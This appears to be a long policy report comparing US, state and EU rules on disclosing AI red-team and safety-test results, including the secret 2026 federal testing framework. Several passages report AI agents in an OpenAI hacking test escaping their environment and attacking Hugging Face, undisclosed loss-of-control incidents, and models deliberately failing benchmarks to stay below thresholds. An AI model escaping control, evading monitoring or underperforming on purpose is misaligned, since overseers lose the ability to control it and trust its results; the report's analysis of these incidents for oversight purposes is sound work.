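| | Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | Executive Order 14409, section 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Computing power used in training: more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Cyber capability, at a level that the NSA's director decides |
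| What the government gets | The company's account of its own red-teaming | The model, for the government to test |
| Dangers | Biological weapons, software flaws, influence on real or virtual events, self-replication | Hacking |
| Training and weights | Reports on both, including security | No request |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis", with no link to release | Up to 30 days, before release to other trusted partners |
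| Power to stop a release | None | None, and no implied one |
| Secrecy | Confidential by statute | Classified benchmarks and nondisclosure rules |

The 2026 order is clearly better than the 2023 duty on one point. Under the new framework, the government does the testing that developers were previously free to skip, so the quality of a developer's own red team matters less.

The scope is much narrower, though. A model that gave excellent help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI's existing agreements let it test for biological risks, but the order does not mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge and gives NIST a consulting role through the Commerce Secretary.

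Defining covered models by capability also means that somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is covered, a problem the 2023 computing threshold avoided. If a developer never asks for a test, the NSA can test only what it can already get, usually the public version after release. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the order's possible gaps, along with criteria that are too narrow and a review that is too short to find the risks.

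### The halt to public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reproduces the account, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that CAISI continued testing models internally and that the White House had told it to take down the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement's text is still available on a press-release service.

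The Journal's sources described something like a contest for control. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security officials to have more say over testing, while other officials complained that the order had set up a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. The investor David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous process could slow the industry down whoever ran it. A short pause in publishing would still have been sensible, since the agencies had 60 days to decide what to classify and a report published during that time could have revealed something they later wanted to protect.

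On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish it (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI.

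The letter was a shrewd appeal to an administration preoccupied with China, but its argument is stronger for some reports than for others. Publishing a Chinese model's weaknesses does the United States little harm, but the decision is harder for an American model that hospitals already use, and Budd did not discuss that case. Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when the agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers. The text is ambiguous, and it may only let the director decide which models are covered.

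The pause lasted longer than the 60 days. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research.

### A framework that only participants may read

The administration finished the voluntary framework on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was complete but did not describe it (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day officials went through it with companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that only companies in the process would see the details. The executive order did not require publication.

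Later that month the NSA's deputy director declined to identify the participating companies, although the agency wanted access to "all" models, according to the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. In September CBS News reported that neither the government nor a company had to release a review's results, or even say that a review had taken place. The public knows about the review of GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that the company had submitted the model and that the process was "productive". Buyers can learn little from that description. The government's independent measurement would have been useful because OpenAI had disclosed that Astra met the company's threshold for critical cyber capabilities.

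Allied governments' early access is also uncertain. In 2024 the American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, each with access before release. Under the new order, the American government's 30 days of access come before a model goes to "other trusted partners". If UK AISI counts as one of those partners, it starts up to a month after the Americans. If it does not, a developer may have to ask whether it can share the model with the British at all. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government qualified, and Conner listed the same question as open in October. The answer matters to outsiders because UK AISI still produces findings that reach the public, such as its comparison of Astra with an older model.

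### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. On 1 September it sued four agencies and offices. Its proposed court order would have required them to release all non-exempt records by 30 September, with an index justifying any they withheld (Protect Democracy (2026)).

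By mid-September the government had already released a first set of 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus read them and wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes.

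On 30 October the government refused to release anything in those categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. The refusal broke that agreement if officials had promised the documents themselves, but not if they had promised only a decision about them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages.

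| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, privileged deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

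The framework is seven pages long, too short to contain a detailed testing standard unless it refers to other documents. The messages to AI labs identify partners whom the government had cleared to use "a covered model" before release, so officials had already treated at least one model as covered. The earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, which means the scheme was operating before its rules were final. CAISI was under instructions to publish nothing at the time.

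As its record of legal authority, the government offers a draft of the executive order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version. Protect Democracy's account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the scheme has no legal authority. That is too strong for much of the scheme, since an agency needs little authority to accept a company's offer to let it examine a model for free. The objection applies better to the 28 messages, in which the government appears to approve a company's customers.

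The government's strongest ground for withholding the framework is national security, and in its letter it predicts "grave damage" from disclosure. That exemption covers only properly classified information. A White House spokesperson had earlier argued more broadly that the government need not publicise material merely because it is unclassified (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Under FOIA, however, the government can withhold an unclassified record only if another exemption applies, and a judge can review that decision. In the documents it reviewed in early November, Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the claims.

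### A small centre that moved towards the White House

The centre that used to publish results had meanwhile lost much of its independence. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after his appointment. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

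In the autumn the government gave the centre its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The reported reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff were informally reporting to a White House office.

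CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some observers told the Associated Press that being close to the president could bring it more money and influence. Others feared that officials could soften its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, and without published reports, outsiders would have trouble noticing if officials softened the findings.

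Some joint work is still published. On 28 October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The questions are realistic and have both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Their willingness to answer did not track how experts weighed each question's benefits against its risks.

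A private partner can publish what it learns with CAISI, at least on chemistry, where the executive order's classified benchmarks do not apply. Scale published DualChem's overall results but withheld the questions so that developers could not train their models on them.

### How much of the secrecy is necessary

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A developer that saw the government's hacking benchmark could train a model to do well on it, or to fail on purpose and stay below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service could use the same questions to measure its own models, or to learn which American systems the NSA considers worth attacking.

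The case for keeping some of the results secret is also fairly good. Semafor's technology columnist argues in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that the scheme mainly gives the government a head start on learning what models can do, and that a state would want to keep knowledge of new offensive and defensive abilities private. If the government announced that one unreleased model can break into well-defended systems, thieves would also know whose weights to steal. But the developers publish much of this information themselves. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its critical level, so a government report with the same conclusion would have revealed little to an enemy and given customers an independent check.

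Secrecy about the rules is much harder to defend. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many days the NSA had with a model, which officials took part, or whether a developer can appeal. The companies best placed to exploit the rules, by building a model that falls just under the threshold, have been allowed to read them, so keeping the framework from researchers and Congress doesn't prevent that.

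The columnist answers critics that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", because the science of testing models is too young for anybody to certify one as safe. The columnist compares this to the early years of aviation, when rules and engineering took decades to make flying safe. If that is right, the framework is probably thin, and publishing it would cause the government some embarrassment but wouldn't harm security. The aviation comparison also weakens the columnist's case, since investigators made flying safer partly by publishing what they learned from crashes.

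The Associated Press prefers the comparison with car crash tests. The US road safety agency crashes new cars into walls and publishes the results, which buyers use and manufacturers fear. But a detailed jailbreak report helps attackers, whereas a crash rating does not help anyone cause a crash, so the comparison only supports publishing scores and conclusions.

Allen worries most about favouritism. The administration has retaliated against an AI company before, and it now helps decide which customers get a new model first. When Anthropic delays a release or OpenAI gets a quick review, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason was a test result, a political quarrel or neither. Even honest officials could not prove that they had treated everyone alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that the public should not have to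 accept conclusions about frontier AI on "institutional faith" alone.

Secrecy also makes defenders' work harder. On 2 December 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies did not name the systems affected. They judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", and the White House repeated this the next day when it met companies that had signed its AI accord (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The agencies urged banks, hospitals and others to upgrade faster but set no technical requirements or timetable. A bank's security chief would have to look elsewhere to find out what needed replacing.

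## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the federal bills

While the White House was closing off access to federal test results, California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring developers to publish some information about their own results. California's Senate Bill 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois borrowed much of it for their own laws.

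California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. It does not mention red-teaming or require developers to publish red-team results. A red-team finding becomes public under this law only if the developer treats red-teaming as part of those assessments and includes the finding in the summary.

California deliberately kept SB 53 modest in scope. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and convened a working group to recommend an alternative. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 carries out the group's recommendations with "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

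### Whom SB 53 covers and which dangers count

California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to any company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's executive order used the same threshold, but it also set a lower one for biological models, which California left out. SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data for general use, so a model trained only on DNA falls outside the law however much computing it uses.

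Only "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish information about risk. Other developers must publish only a few facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A new laboratory with billions from investors but no sales could therefore release a model as powerful as any on the market without publishing anything about its risks.

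The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
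- escaped the control of its developer or user

The second item doesn't seem to cover a criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital's computers, because the criminal is overseeing the model. Such attacks are one of the main dangers that red teams look for when they test hacking. The law also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. That would probably exclude what GPT-4's weapons testers found in 2022 and 2023, because the model mostly saved them hours of searching.

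### What the public gets

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from its own use of its models. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under the framework. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

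The duty to follow the framework is indirectly a duty to test, because a company that promises expert red-teaming before every release and then skips it breaks the law. But each company writes its own framework, and only precise promises expose it to fines, so it has an incentive to be vague. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a promise gets weaker.

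Under SB 53, the summary of outsiders' involvement can lawfully be "None." A developer that did use outside evaluators need not say how long they had, what access they got or whether they agreed with its conclusions. A standard for extensive testing would have to settle eight items. SB 53 specifies the harms to look for, requires a summary on independence and leaves the other six to the company.

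The report is due only when a company makes a model available for others to use, so OpenAI would not have needed one for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back in September 2026 after its own tests.

### What goes only to the state

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They do so every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose and report to the office in writing. The office must limit access to these summaries to staff who need them, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law.

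The same office receives reports of "critical safety incidents". A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to the police or another suitable authority. These reports are also exempt from the records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report that pools the information on incidents and removes names. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the statute does not list the summaries about internal use among the documents they may pass on.

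### Redaction, and what a summary can leave out

In published documents, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It does not have to send that version to the state, and the law does not assign any official to check whether a redaction was justified.

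The redaction rules probably matter less than they seem to, because the law requires only summaries of risk assessments. A redaction is visible and needs a reason, but a company could leave a bad result out of a summary without any sign or explanation. The company would still have to avoid "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses a statement made reasonably and in good faith.

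SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which could matter for the secret federal tests of 2026. If a company's testing agreement with the National Security Agency counts as a contract and forbids any mention of the results, SB 53 does not require the company to disclose them.

### Fines and employees

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Large developers face them for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking their own framework. For the smallest company that qualifies as large, that maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty section does not mention smaller developers, so they face no fine for failing to publish the basic facts required of them.

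The protection for employees may be the stronger tool. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would normally include a company's own red-teamers. A developer may not use a contract or a threat to stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

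The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public. It is also worded to cover employees, so outside experts who red-team a model under a non-disclosure agreement appear to be unprotected.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, and Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. Like California's law, both call for published safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) compares the three states' measures.

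| Law | Date | Main differences from California |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A dedicated oversight office in the Department of Financial Services; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits begin in 2028 | An independent audit every year of whether the developer follows its own safeguards |

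The Illinois audit is the most important addition because it is the first state requirement that someone outside the company examine the work behind the published report. The auditor still checks the company only against its own commitments, and could confirm that a developer had done all the red-teaming in its framework without asking whether that was enough.

### The first eleven months

A system card counts as the report California requires, so the first reports look much like what the large companies already published. The law should have more effect on releases that previously would have had no card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying that the model was not at the frontier. A large developer in California can no longer decide for itself what counts as a frontier model, because the law defines the term by the number of operations used in training. Outsiders cannot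 see that number, however, so they still depend on the company to say whether a model meets the definition.

The main criticism of SB 53 came before it took effect, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no routine way to check compliance. Enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

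California's Attorney General does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, but he used older, more general laws. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. The fine for unfair competition is $2,500 per violation, so a court would have to find 400 violations by one defendant to reach SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. Bonta also asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, which SB 53's penalty section does not provide for.

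According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. OpenAI has not yet answered this in court. It told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major laboratory has found. If the complaint's figures are right, OpenAI disclosed about three times as many incidents to an investigation that began in September as it had to the public. A developer could withhold most incidents of this kind without violating SB 53.

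### Did the Hugging Face breach have to be reported?

The break-in came from an internal test of unreleased abilities, so no transparency report was due. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, conclude that the break-in was arguably not a critical safety incident under any of the three state laws, which define the term identically.

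The definition has four parts. The first three cover theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model. Each requires actual harm, at least a bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must have happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

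Arnold and Llerena assess each condition. The agents got past restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The second condition is probably met, because the evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to show, because the damage fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

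Their analysis dates from the month of the breach, and facts that emerged later make it somewhat easier to argue that OpenAI had a duty to report. The state alleges that hundreds of agents coordinated the attack and that OpenAI missed signs of earlier escapes for weeks. But the developer is the first to judge whether all the conditions hold, and if it decides that they don't, the Office of Emergency Services may never hear of the event. In this case the public found out only because Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI then chose to explain it.

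A report would not have contained much anyway, because the form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the model was in internal use. Arnold and Llerena list other things an official would want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before.

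They want companies to report unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or a failure of safety measures, even if nobody was hurt. They also want regular reports on unreleased models, and would set minimum requirements for the underlying assessments so that a company gains nothing by skipping one. California sets no such minimum for its quarterly summaries, which only have to cover "any assessment" of internal use.

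### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft ran to 269 pages and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that it would also have forced the most powerful laboratories to open up their models.

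The sponsors divided the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. They put the safety rules into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July. The bill copies much of SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold and most of the definition of catastrophic risk. It adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of dangers, which partly closes the gap on hacking in California's law.

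| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, under its own framework | The developer, under a framework that meets federal minimum requirements |
| Outside check | None | Yearly audit for large developers; for the very largest, also a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |
| Full version of redacted reports | Stays with the developer | Also goes to the Commerce Department |
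| Incident reports | Within 15 days, mostly after an injury | Within 72 hours, including loss of control that hurts nobody |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |
| Largest ordinary fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Protection for employees | Yes | None |

The bill's most useful provision for red-teaming would give an Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary could use those requirements to specify how much testing is enough, which NIST has never done, but the bill requires only that they address each subject a framework must cover.

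Licensed verifiers would assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. They would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, with access to its unredacted records, staff and systems. The bill does not require them to attack the model. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, so two verifiers could reach different verdicts on the same company. No test measures whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but verifiers would have to decide that too.

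The public would see a redacted copy of each verifier's report within 30 days. Federal officials or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review any redaction they thought went too far. This procedure, which SB 53 lacks, would address some of the worry about letting a company decide whether to withhold embarrassing findings about itself. The developer's own report with each new model would have to include "information relating to" each risk assessment and its results, wording that still leaves room for a summary.

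The bill would largely resolve Arnold and Llerena's complaint about incidents. Under it, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident whether or not it causes harm, so OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it did not need to report the Hugging Face breach.

### Could the government block a release?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", though the Act would not make developers wait for approval. An order could cover the model's development, release or internal use by the company. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order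 after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. Together, the two orders could keep a model off the market for about four and a half months before the first renewal.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Biden's order and the state laws provide no such way for a bad test result to reach somebody with the power to act on it.

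The section would also limit the government, because no federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to state the evidence in writing, publish final orders with redactions and notify Congress within three days. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A developer with a good case might therefore still lose six weeks of sales.

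### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act uses the term "red-teaming" only once, in section 9. That section would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers to disclose, among other things, the results or methods of red-teaming for catastrophic risks. The bill would therefore stop states from requiring developers to publish red-team results, but it would not require publication itself.

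Accounts conflict on whether the federal bill would override existing state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the June draft would not override the California and Illinois laws. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of all three states would be "federalized". The July text supports the office's account because it bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, although a state could argue that obligations already in force are not "new".

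In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this clause and to the bill's lack of a channel for whistleblowers. On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. Under the outline, state laws stricter than the federal one would stay in force, more companies would need independent verification, and officials could order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. The full text had not come out by 29 November.

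Only one current proposal would legally require government testing of models before release. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has outlined a National AI Charter Act that would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years. High-risk systems would first undergo tests in isolated government facilities, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. It is the furthest-reaching of the proposals, but so far it is only a framework.

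### One rulebook or fifty

Technology companies argue that a developer cannot follow different rules in every state. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, and estimated that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. President Trump made a similar case in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws.

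The argument that differing state laws burden developers is weak for disclosure of frontier model tests, because the California, New York and Illinois laws share their main definitions. One system card can meet California's requirements and most of those New York will impose. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has praised the approach as "reverse federalism", in which states that agree with one another set a national standard before Congress does. The argument would become stronger if states began to require different tests or different auditors.

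In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general sent a letter urging Congress to leave states free to respond to new risks, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Federal rules do have an advantage, as Arnold and Llerena acknowledge, because states often lack the money and expertise to deal with national security threats. California's emergency management office, for example, may be able to do little with a report on a model's ability to help with pathogens.

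### Before the new Congress

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote on a combined package in December. In late November the bill was still being rewritten. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes stronger testing rules more likely to pass the House and gives Democrats less reason to give up state laws in return for a deal. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their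 sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and that the accord he signed with company leaders in September relies mainly on voluntary measures, including internal and external audits.

The states may therefore act before Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and New York's law takes effect two days before the new Congress meets.

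## The European Union's duty to report adversarial testing

The American laws and bills mostly let developers decide how much red-teaming to do. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and document the tests. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Most of what developers report goes to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

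### Which models the duty covers

The Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American rules, so the European duty also covers models trained with less computation. Releasing a model's weights does not exempt its developer.

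The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties consider the threshold of 10^25 operations too low. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the duties, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise it, to consider capabilities as well as computing power, and to give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when the state of the art makes this necessary, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026.

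### Article 55 and the annex

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The evaluation must use standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and it must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". A developer therefore can't comply by reporting that it has done no red-teaming. This closes the gap in Biden's executive order, which covered only tests that a company had chosen to run.

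Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or who should do it. Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation a developer must keep, requires a detailed description of the developer's evaluation strategies and results. Where applicable, it also requires a description of the measures in place for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". A developer could meet the second requirement by explaining how it organised the red team. It has to document the findings under the first, as evaluation results.

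According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer gives this documentation "upon request" to the AI Office or national authorities, who must keep it confidential. Under the Act alone, a company can therefore keep a red-team report to itself until an official asks for it.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. The new Article 56 removes the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity throughout the EU, so the Commission can no longer use that power to extend the voluntary code described below to companies that refuse to sign.

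### The Model Report

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

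Under that chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a developer must send the AI Office a Model Report for each new model, without waiting for a request. On testing, the report must contain:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring method and any comparison with human performance
- how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and how the risk differs with and without safeguards
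- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access, time and other resources that internal and outside testers had
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for having used none

The random samples let officials read what the model wrote, but five samples may include no successful attack. At the 5.7% success rate that Gray Swan measured for Gemini 4 Neon, this would happen about 75% of the time (0.943^5). An official would need 52 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and 213 for a model with a rate of 1.4%. The Code partly addresses this by letting the AI Office ask for more samples and by requiring developers to hand over any transcript that "materially" informs the understanding of a risk.

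The developer must also explain in detail why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make it unacceptable. This is close to what thezvi found missing from Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim version must include the reasons for release but not the test results. A company that released a model on 1 October 2026 could therefore send the results as late as 22 October, after customers had used the model for three weeks. The Code never requires the developer to wait for the AI Office's approval before release.

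Developers must update the report when something undermines their reasoning. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it. A model that never reaches the market, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, needs no report of its own. But each report must describe in general terms how the developer's next models may differ from the current ones, so the AI Office could learn something about an unreleased model from its predecessor's report.

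The copy for the AI Office must be unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The US government now tests American companies' models against classified benchmarks, and a developer forbidden to reveal a result could use this exception to leave it out of the European report.

### Outside evaluators

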